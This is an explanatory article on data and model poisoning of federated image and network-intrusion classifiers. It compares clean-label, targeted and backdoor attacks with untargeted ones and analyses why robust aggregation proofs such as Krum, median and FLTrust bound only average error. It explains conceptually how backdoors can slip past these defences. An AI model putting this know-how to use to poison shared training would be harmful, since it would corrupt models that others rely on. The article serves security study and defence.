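# Clean-label and targeted poisoning of federated image and IoT classifiers, compared with untargeted model poisoning

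## Federated training and the kinds of poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without those parties sharing the data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the change in the model's parameters, called the update. The server combines the updates into one shared model and sends it out for the next round. A client may be a phone, a hospital, a street camera or a device that monitors network traffic. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phone tasks such as predicting the next word on a keyboard or which photos a user will look at again.

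Many federated models are classifiers, programs that assign each input (a photo, a second of sensor readings) to one of a fixed list of classes. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls one or more clients, or the data they learn from, deliberately corrupts the training. Some attacks ruin the classifier for everyone, while targeted attacks leave it working normally except on inputs the attacker has picked. The targeted attacks are harder to notice, partly because the server sees so little.

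### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging (FedAvg), which is still the most common combining rule, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025).

Suppose the shared model at round $t$ has parameters $w_t$. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ samples, cuts them into small batches. For each batch it works out which way to shift the parameters so that the error on that batch falls, and shifts them a little. After one or more passes over its data it has a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns it. The server then averages, weighting each client by its amount of data:

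$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also give the rule in terms of updates. With $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ it becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The two forms are equal because the weights add up to one. The second is more useful for thinking about attacks because it shows that each client moves the shared model by its own update times its share of the data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a sketch recogniser with ten clients that held between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings each, 13,675 in all, so each client had a weight of roughly 7% to 14%.

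However, the formula does not limit the size of $\Delta_k$. A client that sends a change ten times as large has ten times the effect, and robust aggregation, a family of alternative combining rules, exists largely to curb that. The formula also does not check $n_k$, which the client reports itself. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known abuses clients that train on a small dataset and claim it is large.

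All clients start the round from the same $w_t$, which matters when their models are averaged. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters. When the two shared a starting point, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone.

According to Perifanis and Pavlidis, at the end of a round the server has the model's design and current parameters, the class names, the learning rate, each client's sample count and the updates. It has no access to the images or their labels, and it cannot observe the local training. It assumes that each client trained on real data and followed the agreed procedure.

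A server can try to reconstruct training data from an update, with mixed results. In one of Perifanis and Pavlidis's tests, a client took a single plain training step on five sketches. They recovered all five labels from its update, but only with a tuning constant inside a narrow range; the untuned rule recovered four. They recovered the pictures less accurately. The client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but the reconstruction showed a tidy triangle. Using the average update from five or ten clients, they estimated how many samples belonged to each class with 75% accuracy, below the 80% they would have scored by guessing the same number for every class.

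These were privacy experiments with honest clients, and only the last layer of the network was trained. Still, they suggest that reconstructing clients' images would be a poor way to spot doctored ones, because the server would probably recover a typical picture of the class without the doctoring. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their combination.

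### Data that differ from client to client

Samples are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn from the same distribution, regardless of the others. Federated data would be IID if someone shuffled all the samples and assigned them to clients at random, but real clients collect their own. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes this as first drawing a client $i$, then drawing a sample and its label from that client's own distribution $P_i(x,y)$. The data are non-IID when $P_i$ differs between clients.

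McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case, which they call pathological, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the training images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients held only two digits. With the same batch size and number of local passes, a small network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 on the sorted data. FEMNIST, which groups handwritten characters by writer, is a milder and more natural split. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that its clients differ both in handwriting and in how much they wrote.

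For sensors, Vicente et al. (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, imagine two identical security cameras, each facing a garden in a different country. One garden may have a cactus but the other probably never will, so the second camera has no samples of the class "cactus". The objects it does record also look different from those in the first garden.

All this makes it harder to tell an unusual client from a dishonest one. An honest client that holds only 3s and 8s will send an update that pulls the model towards those digits and away from all others, which looks suspicious beside the other clients' updates.

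### Goal, control and labels

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants, what the attacker controls, and whether the labels on the training data still look right. Writers on poisoning tend to conflate these three things. *XFED* (2026) separates the first two as "objectives" and "capabilities", and the labels should be treated as a third category.

An untargeted attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy or keep training from converging, while a targeted attack aims to cause chosen errors on chosen inputs. The attacker may want the model to misclassify a whole class. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, give the example of a model that takes every handwritten 1 for a 7. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the error only when the input carries a particular pattern or property, called the trigger, such as a small stamp in the corner of an image. The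 narrowest goal is an error on a single input, such as one photograph.

A backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy published as AI 100-2 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This is true of artificial triggers, but Raj P V and colleagues also describe "edge-case" backdoors, which rely on rare inputs. An attacker who picks a rare but natural kind of input can wait for it to turn up.

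Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the local training data, and the client then trains on it by the normal procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the update itself before it goes to the server. Lyu and colleagues point out that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning, because any change to the data reaches the server as a changed update. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker who can only slip samples into an honest client's dataset, for instance by parking an oddly painted car in front of a traffic camera, cannot multiply the update by ten.

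The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poisoning applies only to attacks that use poisoned samples. Dirty-label poisoning gives samples wrong labels, while clean-label poisoning changes their features, usually slightly, and keeps labels that an inspector would accept.

One attack takes a position on each of these points independently. In *BRFID* (2026), an experiment on detecting network intrusions, one of three clients relabels attack traffic as benign. The goal is a class-wide error, the attacker controls data only, and the labels are wrong. (The shared model there is a collection of decision trees rather than a FedAvg network; the dishonest client supplies 100 of the 300 trees.) Change the goal or the labels and the rest can stay as it was:

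| Goal | Labels stay plausible (clean-label) | Labels are wrong (dirty-label) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: general failure | Noise added to training images so that the model learns badly | Labels shuffled at random |
| Targeted: one class | Altered images from one class blur its border with another | Every 1 relabelled as a 7 |
| Targeted: backdoor | Trigger added to images that already belong to the class the attacker wants | Trigger added to images of other classes, with the label changed |
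| Targeted: one input | Altered, correctly labelled images shift the answer for one photograph | Near-copies of the photograph with the wrong label |

"Clean-label" and "targeted" describe different properties of an attack, though the two often occur together. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who can set labels can easily cause a targeted error by inserting mislabeled samples, so researchers have mostly studied targeted poisoning under the harder condition that the attacker cannot set labels.

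The clean-label condition is quite realistic in ordinary centralised training. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of malware, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus software assigns the labels. The condition is less obviously realistic in federated learning. The server never sees any labels, so a fully dishonest client gains nothing against the server by keeping them plausible. Clean labels help an attacker when somebody or something at the client checks the data, such as a hospital that reviews its own records, a device that labels samples automatically, or an honest owner who doesn't know that an outsider has tampered with the collection. A clean-label experiment in which the attacker fully controls the client therefore assumes a restriction that the attacker could drop.

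### Uneven terminology

The terms for these attacks vary between papers. Lyu and colleagues call untargeted attacks "random", and Wei and colleagues call them "denial-of-service". Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the security property they violate. Their "availability breakdown" is roughly an untargeted attack, and their "integrity violation" covers the targeted ones. Within integrity violations, they reserve "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a small number of particular samples and treat backdoors as a separate class. Federated-learning papers more often use "targeted" broadly, to include backdoors. *FAROS* (2026), for example, calls backdoors the most representative targeted attacks.

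*FAROS* also uses "model poisoning" for any manipulation of the updates by a malicious client, whatever the goal, and does not treat data poisoning separately. Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks overlap, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list them side by side as if they were alternatives. A Byzantine client may send any update, through a fault or malice, and in a Sybil attack a single attacker poses as many clients. An attacker can use either for poisoning.

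The term "clean-label" is used least consistently. *GShield* (2025) calls it a kind of label flipping, then says in the next sentence that the attacker cannot modify labels. Lyu and colleagues correctly classify label flipping as dirty-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity in their index of attacks. NIST has since reported an error on the page that holds this index, but the double entry looks right because the chapters describe clean-label attacks with both aims.

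### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Poisoning experiments report two numbers, clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test samples that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For the attack that turns 1s into 7s, the chosen inputs are the 1s in the test set. For a backdoor, they are test images with the trigger added, normally excluding those that already belong to the class the attacker wants.

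A hypothetical example shows how differently an untargeted attack and a backdoor can behave. A classifier has ten classes, and its operator holds 10,000 labelled test images, 1,000 per class. Before any attack, the model classifies 950 images in each class correctly, or 9,500 in total, for a clean accuracy of 95%. Suppose the untargeted attack makes the model misclassify half of the images it previously got right, while the backdoor works on 90% of triggered images and does no other harm.

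| Attack | Correct out of 10,000 | Accuracy the operator sees | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 95.00% | – |
| Untargeted | 9,500 − 4,750 = 4,750 | 47.50% | – |
| One class wholly misread as another | 9,500 − 950 = 8,550 | 85.50% | 1,000 of 1,000 = 100% |
| Backdoor | 9,500 | 95.00% | 8,100 of 9,000 = 90% |
| One image, which is in the test set | 9,500 − 1 = 9,499 | 94.99% | 1 of 1 |

The untargeted attack is obvious here, and Vassilev and colleagues say that such attacks are usually detectable from the standard performance figures. *XFED* still ranks them as the more severe threat because they can cripple a model entirely. The two views are compatible, since an operator who sees the accuracy collapse knows that something is wrong but still has no usable model and may not know which client to exclude. The attack is harder to notice if it is mild or starts in the first round. In the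 second case, the operator has never seen the 95% and may well attribute an accuracy of 80% to non-IID data.

Misreading the whole class lowers average accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. A breakdown by class shows nine classes at 95% and one at zero, but an operator who looks only at the average might blame poor training. The number of images assigned to each class gives a second clue, which needs no labels. If the model takes every 1 for a 7, the number of images it classifies as 7 rises from about 1,000 to about 2,000. Both the drop in accuracy and the change in counts are smaller for smaller classes. If the class made up 1% of the test set, misreading all of it would lower accuracy by less than one point. In network data, the most important classes, the intrusions, are often rare.

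The backdoor doesn't change what the operator sees. The test set has no triggered images and the operator doesn't know the trigger, so only the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, can compute the 90%. In practice, though, planting a backdoor may also lower clean accuracy. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a loss of at most 0.8 points in their backdoor runs, which would be 80 images here.

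The attack on a single image lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and only if that image is in the test set. If it is the attacker's own photograph, accuracy stays at 95.00%. Accuracy varies by more than this in ordinary training. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's run without an attacker, accuracy on a fixed set of 5,000 images ranged from 97.60% to 97.74% over 50 rounds, a difference of seven images. Drawing a new test set of 10,000 images would alone shift a score of 95% by about 0.2 points (one standard error, $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 10{,}000}$).

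The invented operator has a labelled test set, which many real operators may lack because clients hold the data. Nguyen and colleagues similarly object that many defences for federated learning on graph data assume a clean validation set, which the server is unlikely to have. Without such a set, the operator would not learn of even the fall to 47.5% until clients or users reported it.

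## What proofs about robust aggregation do and do not guarantee

An operator who cannot measure the damage from poisoning can try to limit it in advance by replacing the average with an aggregation rule that a few clients cannot shift far. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine client can dictate the result of any fixed weighted sum of the updates, including a plain average. If it knows the other clients' updates, it can cancel their contribution and add any value it chooses.

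Nearly all the proofs for the replacement rules concern the model's average behaviour, so they are useful against untargeted attacks but much less useful against an attacker who wants errors on a few inputs.

### Five rules and a small example

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates that reach the server in one round, with at most $f$ of them dishonest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

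$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. The server adopts only the update with the lowest score. (Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.) The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so at most three of ten clients can be dishonest.

Krum's condition applies to the clients in each round, which the server usually picks at random. If 20% of a large population is dishonest, a random sample of ten clients will include four or more dishonest ones about 12% of the time, and Krum has no guarantee in those rounds.

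Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values proposed for a parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest. The server has to set $\beta$ at least as high as the fraction of dishonest clients, whereas the median doesn't require an estimate of that fraction.

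Norm clipping keeps the average but shortens any update longer than a limit $C$:

$$x_i' = x_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|x_i\|}\right)$$

With equal weights, $f$ dishonest clients can then contribute at most $fC/n$ to the average in one round, but these contributions may add up over many rounds.

*FLTrust* (2020) gives the server some data of its own, a small clean "root" dataset of perhaps 100 examples. The server trains on it each round to get its own update $g_0$. It then gives every client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero. It also rescales each update to the length of $g_0$ before taking the weighted average:

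$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|x_i\|}\, x_i, \qquad TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle x_i, g_0\rangle}{\|x_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

In these forms, Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust all ignore the sample counts that clients report, so a client cannot gain influence by overstating its count. They also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

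Suppose five clients, one of them dishonest, train a model with two parameters. The honest updates are (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The dishonest client sends either a large outlier, (−18, 2), or an inconspicuous update, (1.5, 1.5). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, the clipping limit is 5, and FLTrust's server update is (1, 1).

| Rule | Result with the outlier | Result with the inconspicuous update |
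|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2, 2) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 2) | (1.83, 1.83) |
| Norm clipping | (0.61, 1.71) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| FLTrust | (0.98, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.98) |

The outlier reverses the first parameter's direction only under plain averaging. The inconspicuous update does little harm under any rule, but Krum selects it because it sits in the middle of the group and has the lowest score, 1.0, while the next-lowest score is 1.5. This selection satisfies Krum's theorem, since (1.5, 1.5) is closer to the honest average than three of the four honest updates are, but it means the dishonest client determines the model's entire change for that round.

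### Closeness to the honest average

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient that makes "close" precise. For a rule with output $F$ it is the worst case, over all possible updates and all sets $S$ of $n-f$ honest clients, of

$$\frac{\|F - h\|^2}{v}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - h\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the average of the honest updates and $v$ is their spread around it. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/3 for the five clients above. For those clients, Bareilles and colleagues' bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1 and 7.8, and their upper bound is slightly tighter than the 8 from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The spread in the example is 1, so the theorem would have allowed a squared error far larger than the 0.5 that Krum had with the inconspicuous update.

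Multi-Krum is more popular than Krum, but for years it had less theoretical support. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slow version that reruns Krum after each pick, but left open whether the one-pass version is robust. Bareilles and colleagues later proved that it is. If the one-pass version averages $n-f$ updates, its coefficient for the five clients is between 1.3 and 4.4.

If a rule stays close to the honest average in each round, the final model should also be good, but proving this requires further assumptions. The proofs concern the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients send independent gradient estimates from the same distribution, with noise that is small compared with the gradient. With 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest,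 their formula requires the typical error in one honest client's estimate to be less than 1/36 of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks during training, so this condition eventually fails, and the proof guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

Yin and colleagues give error rates. With $m$ clients holding $n$ samples each and a fraction $\alpha$ of them Byzantine, the error of median-based training is of the order

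$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. The trimmed mean avoids the last term but needs stronger assumptions about extreme gradients. With 100 clients, 100 samples each and 10% of clients dishonest, all three terms equal 0.01, so on this scale the attackers cost about as much as ordinary sampling error. Yin and colleagues also show that no method can avoid the first two terms when the loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

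The theorem for *FLTrust* holds for any number of malicious clients, unlike the theorems for the other rules. It assumes strong convexity and that the clients' data and the root data come from the same distribution. Its error bound includes a term that grows as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. For a million parameters and 100 root examples, that term is about 190 times the noise scale of the gradient in a single direction. To keep the term constant, the root dataset would have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but the method's main attraction is that it uses a small hand-labelled set.

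The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so the results that assume strong convexity do not apply to most image classifiers, though they can apply to a sensor classifier built on regularised logistic regression. The theorems above also assume that each client sends a single gradient per round, or the result of a single training step, but clients in federated averaging usually take many steps before they report. The decision trees in *BRFID* have no gradients, so this theory does not cover them.

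### Bias in high dimension

For some robust aggregation rules, the worst-case error grows with the number of model parameters, $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under the weak assumption that honest gradients have bounded variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of clients is corrupt, the median and the trimmed mean can err by about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, while the best possible rules err by about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The gap is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for a sensor model with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 for an image model with a million.

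This is consistent with the small constants in Bareilles and colleagues' bounds, because those constants are relative to the total variance, summed over all parameters. If the noise in honest updates is equal in every direction, that total is $d$ times the variance in any one direction. A Krum coefficient of 7.8 in a million dimensions therefore allows an error about 2,800 times the standard deviation in a single direction, and an attacker can concentrate all of that error in one direction.

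Rules without the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ have existed for some time but were too slow for large models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents one, RandEigen, that runs in time roughly proportional to the amount of data the clients send. RandEigen finds the direction in which the updates vary most, discards those that lie far out along it, and repeats. The proof assumes that fewer than one client in twelve is corrupt, and that the average of the honest updates barely changes if a few honest clients drop out. The second assumption is less plausible with non-IID data, because a few clients may hold all the examples of some class.

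Lee and colleagues caution that an attacker might reach a malicious goal without biasing any single update by much. A limit on the bias would not prevent this, which matters for targeted attacks.

### The error floor from non-IID data

Robust aggregation can misestimate the average even without an attacker, because honest clients can differ widely. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of clients that each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true average is close to zero, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1. The paper's remedy, bucketing, averages updates in small random groups, then applies the robust rule to the group averages. This makes the inputs more alike, but it also lets each dishonest client contaminate a whole group.

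Bucketing cannot always let the server distinguish an honest client with unusual data from a malicious one. Suppose nine clients have data whose best parameter value is 0, and the tenth has data whose best value is 10. The right answer for the group is 1 if the tenth client is honest and 0 if it is lying. The server receives the same updates either way, so its answer will be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, and further rounds won't help.

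The same argument gives a general floor. Let a fraction $\delta$ of clients sit at distance $D$ from the rest, on a loss with curvature $\mu$. The server's unavoidable error is $\delta D/2$ in one of the two cases, which costs a loss of $\frac{\mu}{2}(\delta D/2)^2$. The variance of the honest gradients, $\zeta^2$, is roughly $\mu^2 \delta D^2$ when the unusual clients are honest. Substituting gives

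$$\text{excess loss} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\delta \zeta^2}{8\mu}$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$ up to a constant, for every possible training algorithm. The only camera that records cacti is in the same position as the tenth client. If the server discards its updates, the model loses the cactus class, but accepting them means also accepting equally unusual updates that an attacker has made up.

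There is an exception when the model is flexible enough to fit all honest clients at once. The honest clients' gradients then all vanish at the same point, and an attacker stands out more as training goes on. The theorem requires the mean squared difference between the honest gradients and their average to stay below $1/(60c\delta)$ times the squared length of that average, where $c$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. With $c = 1$ and 10% of clients dishonest ($\delta = 0.1$), the typical difference has to be under 41% of the average gradient's length. Large image networks can often fit all their training data in the end, but the condition seems unlikely to hold early in training if each client has only two of the ten digits.

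A network flexible enough to fit all the honest data can usually do so in many ways, and these may disagree on inputs that no honest client holds. The convergence theorem doesn't account for this drawback of flexibility.

### How much error an average can hide

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the trained model's loss exceeds that of the best honest model by at most $e$ on average. Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker cares about, let $p$ be the probability that an ordinary input belongs to $T$, and write $\Delta$ for the excess loss on an input. Then

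$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = p\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid T] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{not } T] \le e$$

If the poisoned model does no better than the honest one outside $T$, the second term is at least zero, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid T] \le \frac{e}{p}$$

The guarantee allows an excess loss of $e/p$ on $T$, because a model with that excess on $T$ and none elsewhere has an average excess of exactly $e$. If the poisoned model does slightly better than the honest one on other inputs, its excess on $T$ can be even larger.

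With $p = 0.001$ and $e = 0.01$, the permitted excess loss on the targeted inputs is 10. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the honest model was almost certain of the right answer, an extra loss of 10 means the poisoned model gives that answer a probability of about 0.005%. The attacker needs much less than that, since with ten classes any loss above 2.3 guarantees a misclassification. The correct class then has a probability below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher one. Misclassifying every targeted input this way adds about 0.0023 to the average loss, less than a quarter of the permitted 0.01.

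The possible loss on the targeted inputs depends heavily on the size of the target. The next table uses $e = 0.01$, and its last column assumes that the honest model's loss on the targeted inputs is close to zero and that the attack raises the loss equally on all of them.

| Attacker's target | $p$ | Permitted excess loss on it | Probability left for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input (untargeted) | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
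| One class in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A rare class, such as one kind of intrusion | 0.01 | 1 | 37% |
| An unusual kind of input | 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% |
| An artificial trigger that never occurs in honest data | 0 | No limit | No limit |

A tight bound on average loss would rule out an untargeted attack and largely protect a common class, but it would give a rare intrusion class little protection. It would give no protection against an artificial trigger, because an input that never occurs contributes nothing to the average.

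For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues and *FLTrust* bound the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. This kind of bound is better in principle, because if the two are close enough, the model's output cannot change much on any input, targeted or not. The distance has to be very small for this to help, though, and the bound's dependence on $d$ makes that unlikely for a large model.

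For neural networks, the guarantees usually bound only the gradient. Yin and colleagues show that the gradient of a non-convex loss falls below a small threshold at some point in training, and Karimireddy and colleagues bound its average square over all rounds. These results are weaker than a bound on loss, because a poor model can also have a small gradient. They are even weaker for targeted errors. With the logarithmic loss, an input's gradient with respect to the model's class scores never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ in length, however wrong the answer is. If the loss on a targeted input rises from 10 to 20, this gradient hardly changes, and averaging multiplies it by $p$.

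Karimireddy and colleagues state that they are concerned with overall accuracy, not with any subproblem. *FLTrust* lists resistance to targeted attacks among its goals, but its theorem covers only the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones.

### The existence of backdoors and the difficulty of finding them

The argument so far shows only that the guarantees do not rule out a backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a backdoored model exists close to the honest one. The proof starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. If such alterations exist, changing the model instead of the inputs can have the same effect.

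The proof works on one layer of the network. It looks for a change to the layer's weights that leaves its output the same for every ordinary input, and that makes its output for each targeted input match what the adversarial alteration would have produced. These are linear equations, and they have a solution if the layer's activation vectors (its internal responses to the inputs) are linearly independent. The size of the smallest solution satisfies

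$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial alteration, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ the number of targeted examples, and $\rho_l$ a measure of how far the activation vectors are from being dependent. The bound grows with the square root of the number of targets, so an attack on one photograph may need a tenth of the change that 100 photographs would.

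Image networks almost always have adversarial examples, so that assumption is realistic. Linear independence is harder to satisfy, because the layer needs at least as many units as there are samples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, while the layers of a typical fully connected digit recogniser have a few hundred units each. A small network-traffic classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of records falls even further short. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because the proof preserves the layer's exact output on every ordinary input, while a real backdoor only needs to preserve the predicted class. The theorem makes small backdoors plausible in ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't prove that they exist there or that a minority of clients could steer a particular aggregation rule to the backdoored model.

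Wang and colleagues also have two results on detection, for a defender who has the finished network and a function that gives the correct output for any input. Deciding whether the network and the function agree on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result about exact agreement, which no useful classifier achieves. A defender wants to find one harmful pattern in one ordinary network, which may be much easier.

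The other detection result concerns backdoors in regions that random inputs almost never reach. Suppose inputs are uniform over an $n$-dimensional cube, and the backdoored model is wrong only where the average coordinate exceeds three quarters. A standard inequality bounds the probability of reaching this region by $e^{-n/8}$, or about $10^{-43}$ for an image of 784 pixels. (The published proof sketch puts the threshold at one half, which would make the region half the cube.) Elsewhere the backdoored and clean models can be identical and flat, so following gradients does not help locate the region. Real photographs and sensor readings are far from uniform, and a defender who knows something about likely triggers can start from a better point than a random input. The result does explain why testing with any number of ordinary samples can miss a rare target.

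### Poisoned data compared with arbitrary updates

The Byzantine model allows a client to send anything, which may seem too pessimistic if the real threat is corrupted data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, identify a setting in which the two threats are equally strong. Each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$, and a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ ties the personal models to a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

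$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on user $n$'s data $\mathcal{D}_n$. The theorem says that a user can steer the global model to a chosen target with updates that settle down over time if and only if some dataset would bring it as close to the target as desired. The proof first shows that such a stream of updates can do no more than reporting one fixed personal model in every round. It then shows that a user with enough data can make honest training produce that personal model.

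The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a system that learns any user's preferred model once the user supplies enough data. Linear and logistic regression satisfy the conditions on the loss, so some simple sensor classifiers might qualify, but deep image networks do not. The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker may need, and it allows that data to have any labels. In the construction, the attacker labels the data using the preferred model, so training a system to classify 1s as 7s would involve 1s labelled as 7s. An inspector would reject those labels, so the equivalence does not extend to clean-label poisoning.

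In a follow-up without the personal models, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) show that defending against arbitrary updates is not excessive when only data can be corrupt, at least in the order of the final error. If $f$ of $n$ clients train on arbitrary data, no gradient-based method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$. Training with the trimmed mean and momentum (a running average of each client's gradients) achieves that order even against arbitrary updates.

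They also cover the case in which every client is honest but some of its samples are corrupt, as when an outsider tampers with what a camera records. If $b$ of each client's $m$ samples are corrupt, the error becomes of the order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of gradients within a client. Corrupting all the data of a tenth of the clients is thus worse than corrupting a tenth of everyone's data whenever clients differ more from each other than samples do within a client.

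These results assume a smooth loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a small excess loss. Some non-convex functions satisfy this condition, but it may not hold throughout the training of an image network. The error is also still an average, so the $e/p$ argument fully applies to it.

Robust rules can be a poor choice against weak attacks. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider poisoned clients that train correctly on wrongly labelled data. They assume that each poisoned client's gradient lies within a distance $A$ of the honest average. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the plain average then moves by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's output may move further, because the rule also discards unusual honest clients. Peng and colleagues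 prove that the plain average has the better error bound when honest clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous.

The proof of the distance limit covers only softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, and only experiments support the limit for neural networks. A clean-label attacker who cannot directly change the updates probably faces a similar limit, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes the samples' features are unaltered. The theorem again measures success by the overall loss.

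### Certificates for individual predictions

A certified defence guarantees that the model's answer to a particular input would have been the same without the attack, provided the attack stayed within stated limits. Because the guarantee applies to individual inputs, it avoids the averaging problem. CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning), a method from 2021, limits the size of the shared model's parameters during training and adds random noise to them. It then classifies each input by a vote among many noisy copies of the final model. Its certificate holds only within limits on the number of malicious clients, the share of samples they poison and the size of the trigger.

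In a simplified case, suppose the vote is taken over copies of a model whose parameters each receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, and 99% of the copies agree on a class. Because the noise is Gaussian, that class is guaranteed to keep its majority if an attack shifts the parameters by up to $2.33s$ in any direction. But in a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about $1{,}000s$, over 400 times the shift it protects against, and noise on that scale can easily ruin the classifier. With 10,000 parameters the ratio is about 43, so small sensor models are probably better candidates for certification than large image networks.

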